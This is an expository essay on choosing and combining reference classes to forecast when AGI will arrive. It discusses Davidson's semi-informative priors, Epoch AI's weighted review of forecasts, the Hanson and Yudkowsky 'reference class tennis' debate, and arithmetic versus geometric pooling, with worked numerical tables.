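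Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organizations change how they work. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The large gains came when factory owners went beyond replacing steam engines with electric motors and redesigned the layout of the factory and the way people worked in it. In a guide to their thesis published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology.

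This class is a good guide to the delay between an invention and its effects, but a much worse guide to when AGI will be invented. AGI, as defined here, can arrive before anyone has reorganized a business around it. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity and still expect AGI in 2030, with most of its economic effects coming decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that AGI is a clear milestone.

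Even as a guide to the effects, the comparison leaves out that AGI could do work such as redesigning a factory, which an electric motor could not. But AGI couldn't grant its own operating license or make a hospital's patients trust it. How well the electricity comparison holds therefore depends on how much of those forty years went into working out what to do, and how much into getting money, permission and new buildings. The length of a past delay doesn't by itself show how the time was divided.

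### The next change in the growth rate

Hanson's reference class is the rare occasions when growth became much faster. In a 2008 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he counts perhaps four, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and says they came with little warning. He expects people with detailed theories of AI to claim that the next change will be an exception, and recommends treating such claims warily.

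Hanson's reason for preferring this class amounts to another rule for choosing. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) quotes him as saying that it is far too easy to invent new theories and categories. Because people can't easily check a new category when they apply it to something remote, he thinks they should use categories that have already proved useful on more familiar problems, preferably ones that a substantial intellectual community has tested. Economic growth passes this test, but Hanson doubts that "recursive self-improvement", Yudkowsky's term for AI that repeatedly improves its own design, does.

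Unlike the statistical rules, this one can be applied to AGI today. But economists have also long used general-purpose technology as a category, so the rule does not favor Hanson over Narayanan and Kapoor. Economists have tested their ideas about growth mostly on modern economies. That supports using output as a measure of change, but gives much less support to the idea that the transitions from brains to humans to farming to industry follow a pattern.

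Hanson's class allows for a change large enough to alter the growth rate of the whole economy, which the class of ordinary technology projects does not. But it leaves out the deliberate effort to build AGI. No one planned the farming era or invested in it on a schedule, while AI companies are trying to reach AGI and can spend more if they think they are close.

The members of the class also differ greatly. On the figures Yudkowsky takes from Hanson, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. AGI might resemble industry at least as much as industry resembles the evolution of brains, so it could pass Yudkowsky's test for belonging to the class. But four cases that differ this much can support only a very broad forecast. In a 2013 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky says nobody should claim to know that the next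 growth era will have a doubling time between a month and a year.

### The continuation of an AI trend

The narrowest class consists of earlier measurements of AI itself. *AI 2027* uses this class when it extends METR's trend in task length. The data are about the technology being forecast, and each new model tests the trend again. A forecaster who follows Reichenbach in preferring the narrowest class has a good reason to start here.

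"Reliable statistics" are hard to get here. For predicting how long a curve will last, a dozen models on it are closer to one case than to twelve, because they show only that the trend has held so far. To estimate how often such trends continue for another five years, the forecaster needs a class of other technological trends and must decide which ones count. The curve also covers only part of what AGI must do.

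Muehlhauser gives the example of processors, which for decades carried out successive instructions faster and faster. This trend had already survived several changes in the underlying technology, so someone looking at the record would have expected it to continue. It ended in 2004, when engineers could no longer reduce energy use as fast as they increased the number of computations per second.

A researcher looking into this for Muehlhauser reported in the comments that the semiconductor industry's forecasting reports had identified the main obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall between about 2003 and 2005. Yet the 2001–2005 reports projected speeds that were far too high, and the industry didn't lower them sharply until the 2007 edition. The industry described these figures as targets, so it is unclear how far they count as failed predictions. Still, it kept publishing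 numbers that assumed the trend would continue, even though it knew of a specific reason for the trend to stop.

### Reference class tennis

If two people choose different reference classes, each can answer the other with a class that favors their own conclusion. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in a discussion that followed a post by the user taw on 25 November 2009. The discussion started with climate science, and AI was at most a side issue.

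taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, had observed that climate scientists look reliable if they belong with mainstream science, but almost certainly wrong if they belong with scientific-sounding predictors of doom. Yudkowsky replied that a surprising number of arguments between people who are trying to be rational end in "a game of reference class tennis". Another commenter asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not and most carnivorous predators are. taw answered, half joking, that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, and that "animals bigger than me" would be a better class. Muehlhauser picked up the term in his post of 17 July 2013, where he described people who each insist on their own class and, if the disagreement persists, take it and go home.

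Yudkowsky's later post contains a full exchange about the "Singularity", by which he means an explosion in intelligence as AI improves itself.

taw opens by putting belief in the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". He says that the success rate of such beliefs is 0%, so people should dismiss this one too.

Hanson uses the growth eras instead, and expects another one in which the economy doubles every week or two.

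Yudkowsky then says that if he wanted to argue from a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. In that class, predictions that things will go on roughly as before look absurdly cautious.

In the comments, Hanson says that his main objection is to the categories Yudkowsky uses, and that outside views rely on surface features that many people already know to be useful. Yudkowsky replies that he can't see how the discussion should continue once someone claims that their class is better because its categories are closer to the surface. Hanson suggests comparing the categories openly, and asks Yudkowsky to look at how well other people have done with the categories "intelligence" and "self-improving".

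More facts would not have settled much of the disagreement between taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky. taw's class has the most cases, Hanson's has the best measurements, and Yudkowsky's is meant to capture the scale of the change. The classes also predict different things, and none of them directly gives a date for AGI. taw's gives the chance that a predicted new world will arrive, Hanson's mainly gives a speed of growth, and Yudkowsky's is a reason not to expect continuity.

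taw's 0% is also less decisive than it sounds. If the class contained 100 failed beliefs and no successful ones, Laplace's rule would give the next belief a chance of 1/102, or about 1%. That is still low, but it is high enough for the grounds of the particular belief to matter, and taw's class ignores those. It counts a religious prophecy and an engineering forecast as the same kind of case.

Waiting for the outcome may not settle the argument either. Yudkowsky points out that if AI suddenly improves itself, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up instead, they will say it was like the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like the prophecies of Daniel. The class that fits the outcome can look like the obvious choice afterwards even if it was no better than the others beforehand.

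He suspects that people often start with the conclusion and look for a class to support it. In the same comments, Hanson suggests predicting how contact with aliens would go from past contacts between civilizations. Yudkowsky asks why we shouldn't extrapolate from how such contacts grew more peaceful as technology improved, and so expect very peaceful aliens. Cheng's litigants similarly choose whichever plausible class helps them most, since the jury would notice a silly one. A forecaster can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky prefers to give up the analogies and reason about causes.

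### What forecasting tournaments show

A good reply to this objection is that tournament forecasters also have many reference classes to choose from. Someone estimating the chance of a coup in Venezuela could look at coups in Latin America, at oil exporters or at the country's own history. If this freedom made reference classes useless, forecasters who relied on them should do badly, but many do well.

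AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the best-known example. The project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and its combined forecasts won. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams. It also ran a randomized trial of a one-hour training module on the outside view, probabilistic reasoning and common biases. Because the module taught these together, the trial can't show the effect of the outside view alone.

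These results are evidence against the claim that any class is as good as any other. Good forecasters evidently have some sense of which comparisons are useful, even when they can't state a rule. taw goes further and claims that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best detailed reasoning people can realistically manage. The tournaments don't establish that, because successful forecasters could use both reference classes and detailed reasoning.

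The reply applies only partly to AGI. A tournament has many questions, and most resolve soon enough for the organizers to find out who is good at choosing classes, which is how they identified the superforecasters. Roth and Tolbert show that in this situation outcomes can correct at least one of two conflicting models. But the arrival of AGI is a single question, and nobody has a record of answering others like it.

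In the calculations for past technology projects, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gave a 7.8% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/3000 gave 0.3%. If 2036 ends without AGI, that result will be only 1.08 times as likely on the lower figure as on the higher one, so it will provide almost no evidence about which class was better. With 100 independent questions of the same kind, we would expect about eight successes on the higher figure and probably none on the lower one, so the results would usually show which class was better.

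The tournaments' organizers are careful about this themselves. When the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues accused them of claiming to measure extreme risks with contests, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this was never their aim. AGI by 2036 isn't necessarily an extreme event in that sense, but the forecasters have no comparable record on it either.

In the 2009 discussion, Hanson suggested a way to get closer to one best class. Researchers could collect many past disputes, record what each style of argument would have predicted at the time, and check which styles were usually right. For AGI, the relevant disputes would be about old predictions of ambitious technologies, including the ones that failed. Such a record could show, for example, that people who chose growth eras as their reference class did better than people who chose failed prophecies.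 The researchers would still have to decide which past disputes resemble the one about AGI, but they could do so before seeing which class their choice favored.

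## The case for weighing several classes by judgment

A forecaster who can't show that one class is best may use several. AGI would be both the product of a research field and a change in how nearly everyone works, and a class chosen for one of these features leaves out the other. Giving each class some weight keeps both in the forecast. There is no formula for the weights, so the forecaster has to set them by judgment, usually by asking how closely each class resembles AGI in ways that affect its timing.

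Combining several reference classes may let their errors partly cancel out. Davidson thinks that even if he trusts no single class very much, weak arguments from several can together narrow the range of reasonable first-trial probabilities. This works only if the arguments go wrong for different reasons. If every class left out failed projects, they would all make AGI look too easy, and combining them wouldn't correct the error.

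### Davidson's procedure

Davidson recommends three steps. The forecaster lists classes that each pick out some feature of the project, then uses data and intuition to get an estimate or a limit from each one. Finally, the forecaster weighs these results by relevance and combines them, either informally or in a formal weighted sum.

In his invented example, the class of hard computer science problems suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/60, while two other classes limit it to between 1/1000 and 1/100. The forecaster thinks AGI is more like a large collection of hard problems than a single one, so gives that class less weight and settles on the range set by the other two. Since 1/60 lies outside that range, the forecaster has in practice rejected the first class's estimate.

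Davidson ranks his four real classes in a similar way. He finds the past goals of scientific fields most informative. He ranks transformative developments second because he thinks a technology's impact has some bearing on how hard it is to develop, though history may contain nothing comparable to AGI. He thinks the class of present-day projects is highly relevant in principle, since nobody should trust a method that predicts far too many breakthroughs. But he found it hard to turn that objection into a number, so he calls the class only weakly informative. He ranks mathematical conjectures last, even though they have the best data.

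This ranking puts resemblance to AGI ahead of the quality of the data. Someone who cared more about data quality could rank the conjectures first. If 2026 ends without AGI, moving from Davidson's 1/300 to the conjectures' 1/170 would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 4.0%.

Davidson says he did not find it useful to combine the four classes with a precise formula. He favors the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leans toward the higher end, and would pick about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to choose. That is also his conservative estimate from the class he trusts most, so he seems to have used the other classes mainly to check it.

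A good reason to avoid a formula here is that four of his seven figures are limits. An upper limit is a reason to lower an estimate, but averaging the two can raise it. Someone whose estimate is 1/300 has no reason to change it on learning that the true figure is below 1/130, yet averaging the two numbers would raise the estimate to 1/181. The right way to use a limit is to rule out the values beyond it, or to give them less credence if the limit is doubtful.

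### Adjusting the combined forecast

Muehlhauser described a similar method in 2013 under the name "model combination and adjustment". He offered it as a way out of reference class tennis, because people could use several classes and argue about how much weight each deserves instead of defending one. He also suggested saying "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view", because "the" makes one class look like the only one.

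His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A diner might consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, and give more weight to whichever has predicted their enjoyment best. Suppose they pick a Thai restaurant but then eat a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the general comparisons reflects this, so the diner should adjust the forecast for that evening.

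The adjustment step lets forecasters use specific knowledge without ignoring the record of similar cases. For AGI, someone could start with Davidson's classes and then adjust the forecast for what current systems can do. But forecasters have to weight the classes by how closely each seems to resemble AGI, without the kind of experience that tells the diner which sources to trust. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, one reader proposed giving three-quarters of the weight to Hanson's growth eras and the rest to current technological trends, but admitted not knowing how to do this in practice.

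Setting weights by judgment also makes it easy for forecasters to reach the answer they want. If three classes give 2.6%, 4.0% and 7.8%, a forecaster can get any figure between 2.6% and 7.8% by changing the weights, and can probably find some resemblance to justify them. Another of Muehlhauser's readers asked whether combining many outside views amounts to taking an inside view. Someone replied that it does, and that choosing a single favorite class does too. A third reader thought a forecaster could avoid this by fixing the list of classes in advance, much as someone might choose ten experts before hearing the question.

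That would prevent people from adding a convenient class later, but they could still adjust the weights. It would help more if they also wrote down the weights before calculating the result, and published the results that other people's weights would give. (Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, objects to intuitive weighted sums more generally.)

Davidson sometimes asks what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable, and openly uses his answer to limit the inputs until the two are consistent. This can be a sensible check, and it gave him one of his reasons for rejecting Laplace's rule. But a forecast shaped by someone's opinion about the answer can't independently support that opinion.

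### The weights in Epoch AI's review

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of general or transformative AI and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each. Five were explicit models, which the staff rated by how likely the assumptions and method were to be essentially right. The other five were personal or group judgments, which the staff rated by how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI then scaled each person's weights to add up to 100% within each set of five and averaged them.

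It kept the models and the judgments separate because they roughly correspond to different stages of forecasting. It treated the models as ways to form an initial opinion, and the judgments as opinions people reach after considering everything, including the models.

The highest-rated model was Cotra's "biological anchors". It estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution, and then projects when someone could afford it. Epoch AI counts this as an inside view. Davidson's priors were the highest-rated outside view. Among the judgments, the staff gave most weight to Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests and on the forecasting site Metaculus. Eight of its members had predicted when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which is not quite the definition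 of AGI used here.

The table also includes a model of when researchers could copy a human brain in a computer, a 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, and forecasts by Cotra and by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy.

| Kind | Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Model | Davidson's priors | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
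| Model | Growth modes | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Model | Brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 3% |
| Model | Insights in AI research | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Judgment | Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 40% |
| Judgment | Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 23% |
| Judgment | Cotra | 60% | 2040 | 17% |
| Judgment | Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 12% |
| Judgment | AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 8% |

Epoch AI's combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. These dates reflect what its staff trusted in early 2023, and many of the forecasters would give different answers now. The weights are still useful because few people have published theirs.

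The staff disagreed widely about the models. One person gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and Davidson's priors 8%, while another gave them 14% and 43%. If we apply each person's weights to the chances in the table, the five models together give anything from 16% to 41% by 2050. The weights matter much less for the five judgments, which all lie between 40% and 63%, so any weighted average of them must too.

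Scaling the weights to sum to 100% also assumes that one of the listed models is right. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all five are badly wrong needs a separate forecast for that case, and the procedure has no way to include one.

A reader of Epoch's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum raised another problem. The brain-emulation model forecasts only one route, and AI could arrive by another first. If biological anchors and brain emulation were independent routes with chances of 47% and 25% by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 36%, lower than the chance for biological anchors alone. Someone pointed out in reply that many of the other models already allow for brain emulation. Epoch AI's review suggests treating the emulation date as a rough upper limit on the arrival date if other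 methods fail. The effect was small in this case because the brain-emulation model had a weight of only 3%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasts can also rely on some of the same evidence. A reader of the review Epoch posted on LessWrong noted that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation, and that their forecasts, like those of Metaculus and Samotsvety, already took biological anchors into account. Together these four had 92% of the weight among the judgments. The reader described an "echo chamber" and so gave more weight to full outside views such as Davidson's.

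The same reader pointed out that Cotra sets the weights inside her own model by judgment. Her comparisons give requirements ranging from 10^24 operations, at the low end of the human-lifetime comparison, to 10^52, at the high end of the evolution comparison. When Epoch AI's staff gave her model half the weight, they also accepted her weights for these comparisons. Davidson's estimate from training computation also draws on a human lifetime and evolution, so the two models with the most weight share some evidence.

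Another reader of the Forum announcement took the midpoint between the medians of 2089 and 2045, which is 2067, and asked how much weight each group should have. Averaging the two medians would count the models twice if the people who made the judgments had already considered the models. Using only the judgments avoids this but relies on those people having weighed the models well, and most of them didn't publish their weights.

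The same problem can arise with reference classes, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/170 and 1/300, and averages the resulting chances of AGI by 2036 to get 4.8%. If they split the class behind 1/50 into computing goals and engineering goals, each also with 1/50, and weight all four classes equally, the average rises to 5.5% even though they have learned nothing new. They could prevent this by dividing the original class's weight between the two parts.

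The opposite mistake is to average forecasts that rest on independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post about combining forecasts, describes two experts who each start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then finds separate evidence against it and lowers the chance to 25%. Someone who trusts both should conclude that the chance is 10%, because each expert's evidence lowers the odds by a factor of three. The average is 25%, which would be right only if the experts had found the same evidence.

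The best combined forecast for AGI could lie outside the range of the forecasts from the individual reference classes. Whether it does depends on how much the classes overlap, which nobody has measured.

### When forecasters disagree with their own inputs

In Epoch AI's review, people forecasting by judgment expected AI sooner than most of the models predicted. Epoch AI could not tell whether these forecasters distrusted the models or would have given them different inputs. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, made a comparison that helps distinguish these explanations.

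They used forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks that the institute ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. Some of the questions matched inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which came out in May 2023. The model projects when someone will be able to train transformative AI. It is similar to biological anchors, but it uses scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves as training grows, to estimate the computation required.

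With Epoch AI's default inputs, the model gave a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar and the institute replaced the figures for current spending, growth in spending and progress in algorithms with those implied by the superforecasters' answers, which lowered the chance to 53%. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. But when the institute asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. The model gave 65% with the experts' inputs, while the experts' direct answer was 16%.

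So different inputs explain the drop from 76% to 53%, but not the rest of the gap. If the superforecasters had taken a weighted arithmetic mean of this model's estimate and an estimate based on everything else they knew, the model's weight could have been at most 7%, even if the other estimate were zero.

This doesn't show that the superforecasters had considered the model and rejected it, because it appeared after the tournament closed. Hadshar and the institute kept Epoch AI's assumptions about how much computation transformative AI requires. The direct question also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. A superforecaster might expect someone to build very capable AI by 2070 and still doubt that the economy would grow that fast.

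The comparison also can't show which answer is better. People's judgment may include good reasons that the model leaves out, or it may reflect a reluctance to predict dramatic change. Their direct answers were far below the model's result in this case, but judgments were mostly above the models' results in Epoch AI's review, so there is no standard correction to apply. But a forecaster whose direct answer is 14 times lower than their own inputs imply should at least be able to say which part of the model they reject.

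### What to average

People who agree on the classes and the weights can still get different answers if they average different quantities. Suppose again that 1/50, 1/170 and 1/300 get equal weights, and that 2026 ends without AGI. One forecaster might average the median waiting times, which is the same as averaging 50, 170 and 300. Another might average the first-trial probabilities, and a third might calculate the chance of AGI by 2036 for each class and average the results.

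| Quantity averaged | Chance by 2036 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | 4.0% | 2268 |
| Chances of AGI by each year | 4.8% | 2246 |
| First-trial probabilities | 5.5% | 2198 |

The class with the longest wait most affects an average of waiting times, and the class with the highest first-trial probability most affects an average of first-trial probabilities. If the forecaster thinks one of the three figures is right but doesn't know which, they should average the final chances, because the chance of AGI is then the sum of each class's chance multiplied by the probability that the class is right. The weights should be their current ones, after seventy years without AGI, which may differ from those they would have chosen in 1956.

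These three answers are close enough that most people would act the same way on any of them. The choice matters much more when the forecasts are far apart.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose one reference class has a first-trial probability of 1/3000, which gives a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036, and an extrapolation of AI progress gives 50%. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 25%.

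The usual alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.3% becomes odds of about 0.003 and 50% becomes odds of 1. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.055, which is a probability of 5%. Changing the pooling rule therefore has the same effect here as keeping the arithmetic mean and cutting the weight on the 50% forecast from a half to about a tenth.

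The rules also differ in their sensitivity to very low probabilities. If the lower forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.03%, the arithmetic mean would still be 25%, while the geometric mean would fall from 5% to 1.7%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one model is roughly right and nobody knows which. Epoch AI used the arithmetic mean for this reason when it combined the models in its review. The post also objects that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In one example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. The same thing can happen when forecasters divide the future into periods and pool the chance of AGI arriving in each one separately. They can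 scale the results up to total 100%, but then the chance for one period depends on which other periods they asked about.

Defenders of the geometric mean usually have a different situation in mind, in which each forecast is someone's considered opinion and an extreme number suggests that the person knows something. Epoch AI used this rule for the judgments in its review, calling it forecasting best practice. An advantage of the geometric mean is that if all the forecasters see new evidence and agree on how strong it is, they get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on it. This isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean with fixed weights.

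A reader commenting on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which experts watch the same events but stop at different times. Those who watch longer tend to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean of the forecasts does better than the arithmetic mean. The reader says the geometric mean has also consistently done better on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. This is useful evidence about pooling people's opinions, but Metaculus has no comparable record of pooling reference classes for AGI.

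Two examples from the comments show why neither rule is always best. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, and here that is the estimate to trust, because the tenth person looked up the sequence and found that every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it.

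For AGI, a 0.3% chance from a reference class is more like the estimate from the length of the sequence. It doesn't account for what current AI systems can do, so an extreme result isn't a sign of special knowledge. This favors the arithmetic mean if the forecaster thinks either the class or the extrapolation may be right. But a forecaster who treats 0.3% as a starting point, as Davidson intends, shouldn't average it with the 50%. They should estimate how much more likely the recent progress would be if AGI were near than if it were far away, and multiply the odds by that factor. Getting from 0.3% to 50% would require a factor of about 330.

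## The case for a hyperprior and formal model averaging

A forecaster may have to choose the initial weights by judgment, but Bayes' rule determines how they should change afterwards. If a reference class made AGI by 2020 look likely, that class should have lost weight when 2020 passed without AGI. A hyperprior is a probability distribution over rival forecasting rules, and the forecaster updates it in this way. Davidson uses a hyperprior for his final forecast and argues that anyone who gives weight to more than one rule needs one.

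A forecasting rule here is a complete set of Davidson's inputs: a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes, a start date and a definition of a trial. Two rules might have different first-trial probabilities because they rest on different reference classes, or they might use the same class but define trials differently.

### How failures change the weights

Each rule implies some probability that every trial so far would fail. To update, the forecaster multiplies each rule's old weight by that probability, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

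new weight of rule i = wᵢfᵢ / (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

Here w is the old weight and f is the probability of the failures. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the probability that the first n trials all fail is

f = (N − 1) / (N + n − 1).

Davidson gives an example with three rules that start with equal weights and have first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. All three count calendar years from 1956, and 64 years pass without AGI.

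| First-trial probability | Initial weight | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 9/73, or 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 99/163, or 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 999/1,063, or 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with the original weights and 5.4% with the 2020 weights. Most of the drop comes from the first rule, which lost most of its weight because it gave AGI an 88% chance of arriving before 2020.

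The failures enter this calculation twice without being double counted. They lower the estimated chance of success per trial within each rule, and they change how much weight the forecaster gives each rule. The overall estimate therefore falls slightly more than it would under a single rule. Davidson compares a single rule that starts at 1/300, with half a virtual success, to an equal mixture of 1/200 and 1/600. After 100 failures, the yearly chance is 1/500 under the single rule and 1/550 under the mixture. A forecaster who thinks 1/500 is right could recover it by using 0.65 virtual successes in the mixture.

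The update matters much less for rules that Davidson takes seriously. Equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the ends of his preferred range, give a 5.2% chance of AGI by 2036 without the update and 4.4% with it.

### Why fixed weights are inconsistent

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through examples like the following.

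Alex is about to press a red button. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the button works and a 50% chance that it can never make a sound. If it works, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. He doesn't change these weights as he presses, so he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, and three silent presses in a row a chance of 0.75³, or 42%. That leaves a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses, which is higher than the 50% chance he gives to the button working. A bookmaker could offer Alex a series of bets, each fair by his own figures, that would lose him money whatever the button did.

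If Alex updates after each silent press, the problem goes away. His weight on a working button falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first and to 1/5 after the second. The chances of a sound on the first, second and third presses are then 25%, 17% and 10%, which combine to 44%. He gets the same answer by multiplying the 50% chance that the button works by the 7/8 chance that a working button makes a sound within three presses.

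The three rules in the table have the same problem. Suppose someone in 1956 gives them equal weights and wants the chance of AGI by 2036. Averaging the three rules' chances for the whole 80 years gives 47%. Averaging their chances for each year, always with equal weights, and then combining the years gives 62%. Updating the weights after each year without AGI brings the second result down to 47% as well.

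This is a good argument, but it concerns only how weights should change over time. A forecaster who chooses weights today after considering the past decades without AGI is not inconsistent, but would be if they kept the same weights through another decade without AGI.

### Weights that ignore what happened

The calculation works only if the initial weights do not already reflect the failures. Davidson warns against giving a rule a low initial weight because it made early AGI likely, since the update will lower the weight for that reason anyway.

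This advice is hard to follow, because everyone choosing weights now knows that AGI didn't arrive in the twentieth century. In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forum post that announced Davidson's work, a reader suspected him of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson starts with a low first-trial probability partly because AGI is highly ambitious, and the reader thought that people know this only because 65 years of research have failed to produce it. Davidson replied that it would have been fair to call AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his preferred range, in which case the range is too pessimistic.

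Another commenter suggested that the failures may be weaker evidence than they seem. If an early AGI had killed everyone, no forecaster would be around to record the success, so any living forecaster would see a run of failures even if AGI were easy to build. Someone who therefore treated the record as no evidence at all would undo both the change in the weights and the change within each rule, and the three rules in the table would then give a 26% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. This requires believing that AGI built in, say, 1975 would very probably have killed everyone, and accepting a disputed view of how people should reason from their own survival. Few forecasters would go that far, but a weaker version of the argument would still favor the faster rules somewhat.

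### Davidson's final mixture

For his central forecast, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight each to rules that count calendar years, researcher-years, and training computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He sets these weights by intuition. All the calendar-year and researcher-year rules, and one of the computation rules, derive from a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year.

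He also builds a low and a high case, which he considers fairly extreme because each is cautious or aggressive about several independent inputs at once.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on training computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
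| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson's summary gives the late start date as 2000. But his notes show that in the central case the whole 15% belongs to the rule that compares training computation with evolution, which starts counting failures only once a training run had used about 10^21 operations. The other half of the computation weight goes to a comparison with a human lifetime (10%) and to the method that converts research into computation (5%).

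The central probability estimate rises by eight percentage points in the 16 years to 2036, but by only 12 in the 64 years after that. This is partly because Davidson assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year instead of 11%, and spending on the largest training run stays constant, so each year contains fewer trials.

The hyperprior has little effect on the central figure. Earlier in the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson gives each way of counting trials a third of the weight, without updating, and also gets 8%, with a range of 1.5% to 16%. In the low case, the failures had a probability of 94% under the calendar-year rule, 90% under the researcher-year rule and 100% if AGI is impossible, so updating only moves the initial weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 50%, 29% and 21%. Epoch AI likewise notes that the hyperprior and Davidson's other extensions don't change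 his conclusions much.

Updating the weights has more effect on the aggressive rules. Davidson pairs his standard calendar-year rule, at 1/300, with several alternatives, and starts each pair at equal weights. An alternative that treats one doubling of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research ends with a weight of 23%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 13% to 8.3%. A rule based on 21% annual growth in researchers ends with a weight of 38%, and the combined chance falls from 7.6% to 6.8%.

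The evolution rule's weight rises from 50% to 55%, which raises the combined chance from 13% to 14%. The rule gives a high chance of AGI in the coming decades, but because it starts counting so late, it gave almost no chance of AGI before 2020. Failures therefore favor rules that made *past* success unlikely. If two rules count the same trials from the same date and have the same number of virtual successes, failures always favor the slower rule, but a rule with a late start can avoid losing weight while still predicting AGI soon.

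This exception is also a weakness. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures so far have a probability of 61% if the start date is 1956 and 83% if it is 2000. If the two dates start with equal weights, the later one ends with 58% of the weight, even though it also gives the higher chance of AGI by 2036. But it gains that weight by assuming there was no chance of AGI before 2000, which is easy to assume in hindsight. A forecaster in 1956 would have had to predict when computers would become powerful enough.

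### The weight on impossibility

Every rule discussed so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if enough effort continues. Davidson therefore adds the possibility that it never will. He gives that possibility a small initial weight because most experts consider AGI feasible and humans show that general intelligence can exist.

If AGI is impossible, past failures to build it had a probability of 100%, so the weight on impossibility can only rise until somebody builds AGI. How fast it rises depends on which rule gets the remaining weight. Davidson starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on a calendar-year rule.

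| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | Chance by 2036 if possible | Combined chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

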